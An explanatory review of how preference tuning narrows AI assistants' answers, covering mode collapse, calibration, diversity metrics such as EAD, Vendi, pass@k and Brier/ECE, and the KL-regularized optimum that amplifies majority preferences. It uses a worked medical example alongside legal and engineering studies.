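# Preference tuning and the disappearance of alternative answers in expert advice

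## How an alternative answer can disappear

Preference tuning is a stage in training AI assistants. Developers collect judgements of which of two responses to a question is better, then adjust a language model to produce more responses of the preferred kind. Together with the other training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, this makes the model more helpful, safer and better at following instructions. But it also tends to make the assistant give only one answer, often the same one every time, to questions that have several plausible answers. Researchers call this concentration of probability on one or a few of the valid responses mode collapse. It does no harm when the question is a sum or asks for a capital city, but in expert advice the missing answer may be the right one.

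A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. Because each draw involves chance, the same question can lead to different responses, so there is a probability distribution over responses and therefore over answers. The responses "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer, so their probabilities are added together. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of an answer, P(a | x), as the sum of p(z | x) over every response z that gives answer a to question x. Nobody can list every response, so the researchers estimate these probabilities by asking a model each question 50 times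 and counting how often each answer comes back.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the motivating example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right of the abdomen. A clinician might suspect acute appendicitis or a kidney stone on the right side, and could order a blood count and a urine test to find out more. The paper gives no probabilities for this case, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a base model, which has so far been trained only to predict text, puts 50% on appendicitis, 30% on a kidney stone and 20% on something else. If asked a hundred times, it would answer appendicitis about 50 times, a kidney stone about 30 times and other conditions about 20 times. Researchers often call such percentages the model's beliefs, which is shorthand for the distribution and doesn't imply that the model has a mind.

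### What each stage of training does to the distribution

Pretraining produces the base model by training it only to predict the next token in a vast body of text, with a loss that penalizes misplaced confidence. If the leading answer held 70% of the probability on a set of questions but was right on only 60% of them, moving some probability to other answers would reduce the loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining usually makes such easy improvements. In more than 650 experiments on base and tuned models, they found that when base models answered straight away, nearly all of them gave their leading answer about as often as it was right. This suggests that a base model's 50% for appendicitis would roughly reflect how often that answer is right. But the questions came from trivia and mathematics, and the main test covered only the leading answer, so the 30% for a kidney stone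 has weaker support.

Everything that follows is post-training, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a set of objectives that developers apply in various orders. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers assemble prompts with example responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses through the same next-token prediction as before, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes for one open recipe. The model's output distribution moves towards the examples, so whether it learns to answer questions about abdominal pain with one diagnosis or three depends on how many the examples give.

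Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses instead of examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which predicts how human raters would score a response, and then train the language model to earn high scores. A KL penalty discourages the language model from moving away from its starting distribution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Neither method requires the model to answer "appendicitis" only as often as that is the true diagnosis, and a modest lead for one answer can grow into near certainty.

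Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A response usually receives 1 if its answer passes and 0 if it fails, so always giving the most likely answer maximizes the average reward. If the 50/30/20 split is accurate, a model that always answers appendicitis averages 0.50. A model that answers in proportion to its probabilities averages 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, even if "something else" counts as correct whenever the cause is neither of the other two. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), most benchmarks contain a similar incentive because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

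The developers of the Olmo 3 family of models publish a copy from every training stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the reasoning version went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. They also found that the stage at which most variety disappears depends on the training data.

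Each training stage usually changes both the data and the objective, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed the model. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the DPO version of Mistral-7B was badly miscalibrated and that the base and SFT versions were better, but the DPO version had also seen more data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used the same data for each method. SFT gave a small model well-calibrated confidence, and both DPO and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. The rejected responses in that DPO run were random wrong labels or empty text, so they did not reflect human preferences, which suggests that the objective itself made calibration worse. Accuracy can improve even as calibration worsens. Across six models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration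 error by 13.1%.

### Three losses that are easy to confuse

Suppose a hundred people describe the patient to a tuned assistant and it tells all of them the answer is appendicitis. The assistant has lost variety across samples, meaning that its answers no longer differ when the same question is asked many times. If one of those responses names no other condition, it has also lost alternatives within an answer, measured by the number of distinct plausible possibilities that one response names. The response may also put appendicitis at 95% when the findings support only 50%. That is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the assistant is right.

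Any one of these can happen alone. An assistant could send all hundred people the same sentence, giving appendicitis a 50% chance, a kidney stone 30% and something else 20%. Its answers would not vary, but every reader would see the full list with accurate probabilities. Another assistant might name only appendicitis in 50 responses, only a kidney stone in 30 and only some other condition in 20, each time with the accurate percentage. Its answers would vary and its probabilities would be right, but each reader would learn of only one possibility. A third assistant might list every possibility in every response, with appendicitis first in 50, a kidney stone first in 30 and some other condition first in 20, and always assign 90% to the first. Its answers would vary and every reader would see the full list, but the probabilities would be wrong.

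Earlier work drew part of this distinction. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term "Overton pluralism" for a model whose single response covers the whole range of reasonable answers, and "distributional pluralism" for a model whose answers match the spread of answers in a given population. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) also uses both terms and observes that tuned models write longer responses, so some of the variety missing across samples may have moved inside the response. It also cautions that less variety can be an improvement, since a model that solves a mathematics problem should return the correct answer rather than a range of wrong ones.

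Experiments on real models show that training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate while making its answers less varied. Puri and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-8B, on short patient descriptions that can each have several acceptable diagnoses. One version learned by plain RLVR. Another had to state a confidence along with its diagnosis, and lost reward in proportion to the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome. The second version's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 2 percentage points, compared with 34 for plain RLVR. Yet it gave the least varied answers of any method in the comparison. On a scale where 1 means that three samples contain three different diagnoses, it scored 0.50, and plain RLVR scored 0.62.

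The same two models could still produce the other diagnoses. When the researchers prompted them for several diagnoses in one response, nearly all the diagnoses they named were distinct. But the accuracy of the first-named diagnosis fell from 0.50 to 0.42 for plain RLVR and from 0.55 to 0.32 for the version with the confidence term.

A model can also be poorly calibrated when its answers vary widely. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems. The most frequent answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples.

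Some of the confusion comes from two uses of the word "confidence". Nakkiran and colleagues measure it as the leading answer's share of repeated samples. By that measure, an assistant that always returns appendicitis is 100% confident, and a loss of variety is also a loss of calibration wherever the answer is sometimes wrong. A reader sees only the confidence stated in the text, which could be 50% every time. Even when the stated confidence is modest, the response may not mention the alternatives. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss premature closure, or settling on a conclusion before the available information supports it. They note that a model may express low confidence and still commit to an answer because its training favours responsiveness.

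### What the reader of one response cannot see

People who ask an assistant for advice usually read one response and act on it. Variety across samples is of little use to them because they see only one, and they cannot tell from it what was left out. Hu and colleagues describe the chat window as a bottleneck that compresses a distribution into a single text, and cite evidence that users overestimate a model's accuracy when they cannot see its uncertainty.

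The omission affects which tests the patient with abdominal pain gets. Both the blood count and the urine test are reasonable on these findings, but someone who has read only about appendicitis has little reason to order the urine test, which is the one more likely to point to a kidney stone. In the illustrative numbers, a kidney stone is the true cause for three in ten of these patients.

In law, two competent readers can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. US federal appeals courts typically hear cases in panels of three judges, and a two-to-one split marks a question on which experts disagree. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) turned 500 such cases into short questions, with the facts and the best arguments for each side, and asked three leading models of late 2024 who should win. Each model answered each question 20 times,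 at settings meant to remove randomness. Claude 3.5 still picked different winners across runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared opposing responses from the same model found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the arguments were weighed.

A client who received one of those responses would see a respectable case for one winner, with no sign that asking again might favour the other party. The prompts required a single winner, so we cannot tell from the experiment how often a model would leave out the losing side on its own. A consistent answer was no safer to rely on. Claude 3.5, the most consistent of the three models, agreed with the actual court only 52.9% of the time.

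An alternative answer can disappear when engineers trace a fault. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, tested AI agents on 12 past incidents with driverless mining trucks. In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, beside a forbidden drop, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The person who filed the report had noticed the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The actual fault was in another component. Above a certain speed, the software stopped searching for undrivable ground, so it failed to detect the edge when the truck briefly went over the limit. A single agent, working from the report and the truck's recorded data, offered three hypotheses, all of which treated the incident as a braking problem. Counting the hypotheses would not have revealed the loss, because all three were versions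 of one theory and gave the reader no real alternative.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports on 48,000 simulated diagnoses of cloud software failures by six open models. In a labelled sample of about 3,000 runs, fixating early on one hypothesis and neglecting the others was among the clearest predictors of a wrong result. Correct diagnoses were at least 45% less likely when a model did this. This is a correlation, and a hard case could cause both the fixation and the error.

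Neither the legal study nor the two engineering studies compared an assistant with its base model. In all three, people received one answer where several deserved attention, but we cannot tell from these studies whether training removed the others or the model never had them. The remaining questions are how far preference tuning causes these three losses and what developers and users can do about them.

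## How the loss of alternatives is measured

Researchers measure variety across samples by comparing many responses to the same question with one another. They measure alternatives within an answer by comparing the options it names with a list of acceptable answers, and they measure calibration by comparing stated probabilities with what turned out to be true. A finding about "diversity" or "confidence" is hard to interpret unless we know which measure was used.

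### Variety across samples

In one hypothetical set of ten responses about the patient with abdominal pain, five name appendicitis, three name a kidney stone and two name diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall). This matches the invented 50/30/20 split, with diverticulitis standing in for "something else". In a second set, all ten responses name appendicitis. A good measure of diversity should score the first set well above the second.

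The oldest approach counts words. The "distinct" score divides the number of different words in a set of responses, N, by the total number of words, C. It punishes length, because the longer a text runs, the more often it repeats words it has already used. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, corrected for this by dividing by the number of different words that C random draws from a vocabulary of V words would produce:

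EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) divides the number of different words in a text by the number expected from random draws. With a vocabulary of 30,522 words, 17,000 random draws should yield about 13,000 different ones, so the formula divides by 13,000 instead of 17,000. Researchers often apply it to n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) as well as to single words. When Liu and colleagues compared ten methods of generating everyday dialogue, the new score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with human ratings of diversity, compared with 0.42 for the old score. On film subtitles, the correlation rose only from 0.62 to 0.65.

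Correcting for length leaves a bigger problem, which is that the same answer can be given in different words. The responses "The likely cause is appendicitis", "Appendicitis would explain these symptoms best" and "This sounds like an inflamed appendix" contain 17 words in total, 16 of them different, and score 0.94. The responses "The likely cause is appendicitis", "The likely cause is a kidney stone" and "The likely cause is diverticulitis" also contain 17 words, but only nine are different, so they score 0.53. The measure therefore gives a higher score to the set with one diagnosis than to the set with three.

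Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowd workers to write sets of responses that all varied in wording, but only half of which varied in content. Measures based on n-grams gave both kinds of sets nearly the maximum score. For dialogue, Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, report that the distinct score had a correlation of 0.89 with the intended level of diversity when a model wrote the responses and the experimenters varied its randomness, but only 0.34 on the sets that people wrote. Human ratings of the sets that people wrote had a correlation of 0.63.

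Measures of wording and meaning can also move in opposite directions in tuned models. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the reasoning version, while a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who looked only at the wording would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

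That second measure relies on sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity. The mean distance is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of responses. Suppose an ideal embedding model gives two responses a similarity of 1 if they name the same diagnosis and 0 if they don't. The ten varied responses form 45 pairs, of which 31 name different diagnoses, so their mean distance is 31/45, or 0.69. The mean distance for the ten appendicitis responses is 0.

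The Vendi score uses the same similarities but returns something easier to interpret. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. The calculation starts with a table K of the similarity between every pair of the n responses. It then takes the eigenvalues λ of K/n, which add up to 1, and computes

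Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

With the ideal embedding model, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the diagnoses, which are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The Vendi score is exp(1.03), or 2.8, so the set is about as varied as 2.8 completely different responses. Ten identical responses score 1. Mean distance rises more slowly as the number of different answers grows. In a large sample, two equally common answers give a mean distance of 0.5, four give 0.75 and eight give 0.875, while the Vendi scores are 2, 4 and 8.

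Both measures depend on the embedding model. A real model would probably place appendicitis and a kidney stone fairly close together, since both answers concern abdominal pain. If it gave every pair of different diagnoses a similarity of 0.5, the mean distance would fall from 0.69 to 0.34 and the Vendi score from 2.8 to 2.3, even though the answers were the same. Scores from studies that use different embedding models are therefore hard to compare.

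Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of this type. They distinguished the number of categories in a set, how evenly the items are spread across them, and how far apart the categories are. The three hypotheses about the mining truck's brakes would score low on the last property. They built series of datasets, each with 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, in which only one of the three properties increased, and checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. Mean distance, the most popular measure, did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the right order fell by about half on real text. A measure called Graph Entropy had the highest correlation on real text, at 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77.

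Su and colleagues advise against using mean distance at all. But they tested very large sets of single sentences, and studies of language models often compare a handful of longer responses, so their ranking of measures may not apply to those studies. Karouzos and colleagues report both mean distance and the Vendi score for sets of 16 responses. They acknowledge computing both from the same similarities, so agreement between the two measures isn't independent confirmation.

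Another approach counts contradictions. An inference classifier takes two sentences and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst compare every pair of responses in both directions and add 1 for a contradiction, 0 for a neutral pair and −1 for an implication. If the ten varied responses each state their diagnosis without hedging, a perfect classifier finds 62 contradictions and 28 implications, for a score of 34. The ten appendicitis responses score −90. On the sets that people wrote, a version that weights each label by the classifier's probability correlated at 0.62 with the intended diversity, almost the same as the human raters' scores did.

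Contradiction scores depend on how firmly responses are worded, which is a drawback when measuring advice. "It could be appendicitis" doesn't contradict "it could be a kidney stone", so if all ten varied responses used such wording, the 62 contradictions would become neutral and the score would drop from 34 to −28. The classifiers are also trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare the first sentence of one response with the first of another, and so on. This can miss a disagreement when the diagnosis comes in a different place in each response. They also note that a high score can reflect incoherence rather than a real range of views.

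None of these measures assesses the quality of the answers. Ten different absurd diagnoses would get a top score, and Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing the Vendi score with a measure of quality. Poor answers can also make some measures less accurate. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that word-based measures often correctly identified the more diverse of two sets when the sentences were good, but their accuracy fell below 40% in some cases when the sentences were poor. Measures based on meaning remained accurate in both conditions.

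### Alternatives within an answer and over several attempts

Counting useful alternatives requires a reference set, a list of answers that someone has accepted as plausible. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the model gives. Suppose the reference set for the running case contains appendicitis, a kidney stone, diverticulitis and Crohn's disease. A response that includes only appendicitis has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. One that includes appendicitis, a kidney stone and migraine has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.5. "Coverage" usually means recall, but Puri and colleagues define it as the share of the model's answers that are correct, which is precision.

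When users or software can ask more than once, a common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. Researchers collect n attempts, count the c that are right, and work out how often a random selection of k would include one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the patient has a kidney stone and 30 of 100 responses name it, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 0.84. For a model that answers appendicitis every time, both are 0. But pass@k depends only on whether at least one of the k attempts is correct, so five attempts that name the right diagnosis once and repeat appendicitis four times score the same as five that also raise three other conditions worth testing for.

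Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, propose a measure that keeps counting. For attempts y₁ to y_k at a task,

VTC = u(τ(y₁) ∪ τ(y₂) ∪ … ∪ τ(y_k))

The function τ checks an attempt and converts its valid content into a set of standard outcomes. The union combines the sets from all attempts, counting each outcome once, and u scores the result. For diagnosis, the score is the share of the reference conditions that the attempts cover. Suppose one attempt names appendicitis and a kidney stone, and the next names appendicitis, diverticulitis and migraine. If three of these conditions are among the four in the reference set, the score is 0.75. To estimate the score for k independent attempts, the researchers collect more than k attempts and apply the pass@k formula to each reference condition separately.

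The benchmark VTC-Bench contains five tasks: designing molecules, repairing software, writing tests that expose bugs, finding evidence and diagnosing patients. Each task has its own rule for when two results count as the same. For example, two software repairs count as the same if they change the same functions, and two molecules count as the same if they share a core structure.

The diagnosis task uses 302 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The reference answers for each case are the physicians' differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, plus the final diagnosis. The researchers matched each condition to an entry in UMLS, a large catalogue of medical concepts that groups synonyms, which left a median of eight concepts per case. In each attempt, a model reads the patient's history, lists up to seven diagnoses and looks up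 the catalogue entry for each. It gets credit only for exact matches with the reference concepts.

Le Bronnec and Yokota tested four open models in 24 configurations, running each model at three temperatures (a setting that controls how often a model draws less likely tokens), with and without written reasoning before the answer. In four of the five tasks, the configuration with the best coverage after one attempt was no longer the best after several. In diagnosis, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning at the lowest temperature had the best coverage after one attempt. After five attempts, Qwen3.6-27B without reasoning at the middle temperature covered more of the reference concepts than that DeepSeek configuration, 35.8% compared with 33.6%.

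The mismatch was greater when configurations were ranked by precision, which is closer to how people usually compare models. GLM-4.7 with reasoning at the lowest temperature had the highest precision in diagnosis, 27.1%, but its coverage after five attempts was 29.2%, the second lowest of the 24. The Qwen configuration with the highest coverage had a precision of only 19.6%. No configuration was in the top five on both measures. Across all five tasks, the top-five lists for single-attempt quality and for coverage shared 10 of 25 places.

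Simple counts of different outputs did little better overall, with 11 of 25 places shared. They matched four of the top five in diagnosis, but there the researchers had counted only phrases that corresponded to a reference concept, so the count already included a check on quality. In software repair, counting different working patches identified none of the top five.

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 improved coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons, but in 25 of those 38 the quality of single attempts fell. Reasoning before the answer improved quality in 44 of 60 comparisons but coverage in only 36. In a separate experiment, models were shown their earlier attempts and asked for something different. In diagnosis, this lowered coverage in seven of eight configurations and by 7.9% on average, compared with the same number of independent attempts.

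These results show that choosing a model by its single best answer can mean choosing one that offers fewer useful alternatives. They don't show that preference tuning is responsible, because the benchmark compares finished assistants only with one another, not with their base models. Even the best configuration found little more than a third of the reference concepts in five attempts, but this figure may understate how well the models diagnose. The strict matching gives no credit for a broader or narrower version of the right condition, and a model that diagnoses well also loses credit if it looks up the wrong catalogue entry.

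### Calibration

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. For K answers with stated probabilities q,

Brier = (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Suppose that the patient turns out to have a kidney stone. A response that gave appendicitis 50%, a kidney stone 30% and something else 20% scores (0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2²)/3 = 0.26. A response that said only "appendicitis, 95%" scores 0.95², or 0.90.

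The list did better, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first averages three statements and the second covers only one. The lone response's score includes no penalty for leaving out the kidney stone. If we treat that response as having given 0% to each of the other two possibilities, its score becomes (0.95² + 1² + 0²)/3, or 0.63. The gap is then much smaller, though still wide. One case is also not enough to show which response was better calibrated. If the cause had been appendicitis, the list would have scored 0.13 and the lone response less than 0.01.

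A third response, "Appendicitis, 50%", shows a more serious limit of the Brier score. This response scores 0.25 whatever the patient has, so in the kidney stone case it scores slightly better than the list that named the right diagnosis. Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence in one specific answer from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all possible answers, and the Brier score of a single answer measures only confidence.

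Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at many answers together. Researchers sort L answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (|B_m|/L) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

where |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m. If an assistant tells a hundred such patients "appendicitis, 95%" and 50 of them have it, its ECE is 0.45. If it tells them all "appendicitis, 50%", its ECE is 0. It would still be 0 if half the patients had textbook appendicitis and the other half plainly didn't, although a doctor could tell them apart. The Brier score would catch this, since perfect predictions would score 0 and the flat 50% would score 0.25.

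Puri and colleagues extend both measures to sets of answers. They average the Brier score over every answer in the set, as in the calculation above. Their set ECE compares the confidence in the set with how often at least one of its answers is right. If only one answer can be correct, the confidence in the set is the sum of the individual probabilities. A response that gives appendicitis 50% and a kidney stone 30% has a set confidence of 80%, and it is well calibrated if one of the two is the cause in 80 of 100 such patients. When several answers can be correct, the researchers use 1 − Π(1 − qᵢ), which would give 65% for the same two probabilities and assumes that the answers are right or wrong independently. Set ECE does not depend on how the probability is divided within the set. A response that gave appendicitis 10% and a kidney stone 70% would score just as well, but would mislead the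 reader about which is more likely.

### Reference lists, padding and model judges

Coverage and precision are only as reliable as the reference list. Physicians can reasonably disagree about what belongs on a differential diagnosis, and a list written by one physician reflects only that physician's view. If the physician who wrote the list for the running case had not thought of a pelvic infection, a model that suggested it would lose precision for a sensible answer. Le Bronnec and Yokota acknowledge that their fixed lists may omit plausible diagnoses. They argue that every configuration is scored against the same list, which makes comparisons between models consistent but leaves the absolute scores hard to interpret. The comparisons could still be unfair if one model tends to suggest the conditions that the physicians left out.

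A model can also raise its score by padding its list. Recall never falls when a response names more conditions, so a response that named forty would probably cover all four in the running case. Its precision would then be only 0.10, so recall should be read alongside precision. Padding can also improve the Brier score without adding useful information. Adding seven far-fetched conditions at 0% each would lower the 50/30/20 list's score from 0.26 to 0.08. VTC-Bench limits each attempt to seven diagnoses, but five attempts can still name 35, and the wrong ones don't reduce coverage.

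Some benchmarks penalize models for listing too many diagnoses. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a rule that counts only a model's best N diagnoses, where N is the length of the reference list. The rule also subtracts a point for every diagnosis beyond ten or twice N, whichever is larger. With five reference diagnoses, a model that lists five right and five wrong ones still gets full marks. That may be too lenient for patients, since each extra diagnosis could lead to another test.

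Scoring also requires deciding whether a model's wording matches the reference, and researchers often use another language model for this. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) found that its judge model agreed well with doctors overall but sometimes treated clinically equivalent terms as different. In a test of alternatives, that error would make a model seem to have missed a diagnosis it had named. VTC-Bench doesn't use judge models for scoring, although its developers used an AI system to match the physicians' diagnoses to catalogue entries.

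How reliable a judge model seems depends on how many experts it has to match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compared 13 studies in which judge models agreed with human experts 66% to 96% of the time (median 83%). One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

Differential diagnoses seem to be harder to score than single diagnoses. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared scores from a panel of judge models with scores from panels of physicians. The rank correlation fell from 0.68 for the main diagnosis to 0.52 for the differential, and the agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.44 to 0.22. Yet when other physicians rescored a sample of the cases, they matched the original panels less closely than the judge models did. Doctors also disagree about what makes a good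 list, so replacing the models with doctors would not by itself make the scores reliable.

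## Why preference training turns a small lead into near certainty

An assistant's answers can lose variety even when every step of its training works as intended. RLHF trains a language model to earn a high reward while staying close to the model it started from, and we can calculate the distribution of answers that best balances these two goals. With the settings developers usually choose, that distribution can put nearly all the probability on one answer, even if raters only slightly preferred it.

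### The objective and its optimum

For a given question, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. RLHF aims to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

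The KL penalty is often small. If the model in the running case moved all its probability to appendicitis, which started at 50%, the KL divergence would be log(1/0.5), or 0.69. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.07, so a small gain in average reward could outweigh the penalty for dropping every other diagnosis.

To find the exact optimum, we can combine the two sums and write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β). The objective becomes

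−β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

The products π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1, so we divide them by their total, Z, to get a proper distribution:

T(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from T. Changing π doesn't affect Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals T. The best possible model therefore multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. DPO has the same optimum.

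When we compare two responses, Z cancels:

T(a)/T(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The difference in reward is divided by β in the exponent, so a small β magnifies it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

Some papers use β for the inverse of the β used here. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), the optimum multiplies each starting probability by exp(β × reward), so a larger β means a weaker penalty. That paper's β = 10 corresponds to β = 0.1 here.

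### Majority amplification

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that raters prefer response a to response b with probability exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))). The odds of preferring a are then exp(r(a) − r(b)). If 60% of raters prefer a and 40% prefer b, the odds are 1.5 and the difference in reward is log 1.5, or about 0.41.

The optimum raises those odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, odds of 1.5 become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, it would end up giving answer a about 98% of the time and answer b about 2%.

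Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) state this as a general result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share p of raters prefers y to the only alternative, the optimal probability of y is proportional to π₀(y) × p^(1/β). They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. The table shows the final probability of the preferred answer when the two answers start equally probable.

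| Raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% to 40% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% to 20% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the model would reproduce the raters' split. But raising β also keeps the model closer to its starting point in every other respect, so Slocum and colleagues propose soft preference learning, which controls variety separately.

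An answer that starts behind can still win. Suppose that raters prefer a diagnosis of kidney stone to one of appendicitis by 60% to 40%. Appendicitis starts with a lead of 50 to 30, but at β = 0.1 the kidney stone ends up with 97% of the two answers' combined probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a formula for the value of β at which two answers tie, which is the difference in reward divided by the log of the ratio of their starting probabilities. Here it is 0.41/0.51, or about 0.8, and the raters' preferred answer wins only when β is below that value.

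The result extends to more than two answers if p is the share of raters who like a response best and their choices fit a single scale of reward. Suppose 40% of raters prefer the appendicitis response, 35% the kidney stone response and 25% the third response. With the usual starting split of 50/30/20 and β = 0.1, the optimum is about 86/14/0.3, so the third response nearly disappears even though a quarter of raters like it best.

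Whether this does harm depends on why the raters disagreed. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and note that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. If one response is better and 40% of raters missed that, amplifying the majority preference removes noise, as taking a vote would. But the minority may be right. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical methods and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a model that almost always tries the classical approach will keep failing.

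The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same difference in reward, 0.41, in both situations. It would also assign 0.41 if raters had no view on the diagnosis and 60% of them found the appendicitis response better written. Raters compare whole responses, so a preference for clear prose could remove a diagnosis from the model's answers even though nobody had judged it to be wrong.

### Typicality bias

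Majority amplification starts from a preference between two responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a reason why raters would tend to prefer the response that was already more likely, even when the two are equally useful. They cite psychological research showing that people like things they have met before and are more inclined to believe text that is easy to process. Raters should therefore favour typical text, and a base model's probability for a text is a reasonable measure of how typical it is. Zhang and colleagues add this bias to the reward:

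r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here r_true is how useful the response really is, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which is the same for every response to a question and cancels out.) Substituting this reward into the optimum gives a distribution proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

When the responses are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6. In the running case, 0.5⁶ is 0.0156, 0.3⁶ is 0.0007 and 0.2⁶ is 0.00006. After rescaling, the 50/30/20 split becomes about 95/4/0.4, even though no rater thought appendicitis was the better diagnosis.

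Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as a cause in the data, whereas earlier researchers blamed the algorithm. But the power depends on both the bias in the data and β, the weight of the algorithm's penalty. At β = 1, the same bias would change a 50/30/20 split only to about 58/27/15, so a mild preference for familiar text leads to near certainty only when the penalty is weak.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the response to which a base model assigned higher probability was also rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness,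 the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

These figures are good evidence that raters favoured typical text, but correctness is only one part of usefulness. Typical text may also be clearer or better organized, so some of the apparent bias may be a preference for real quality.

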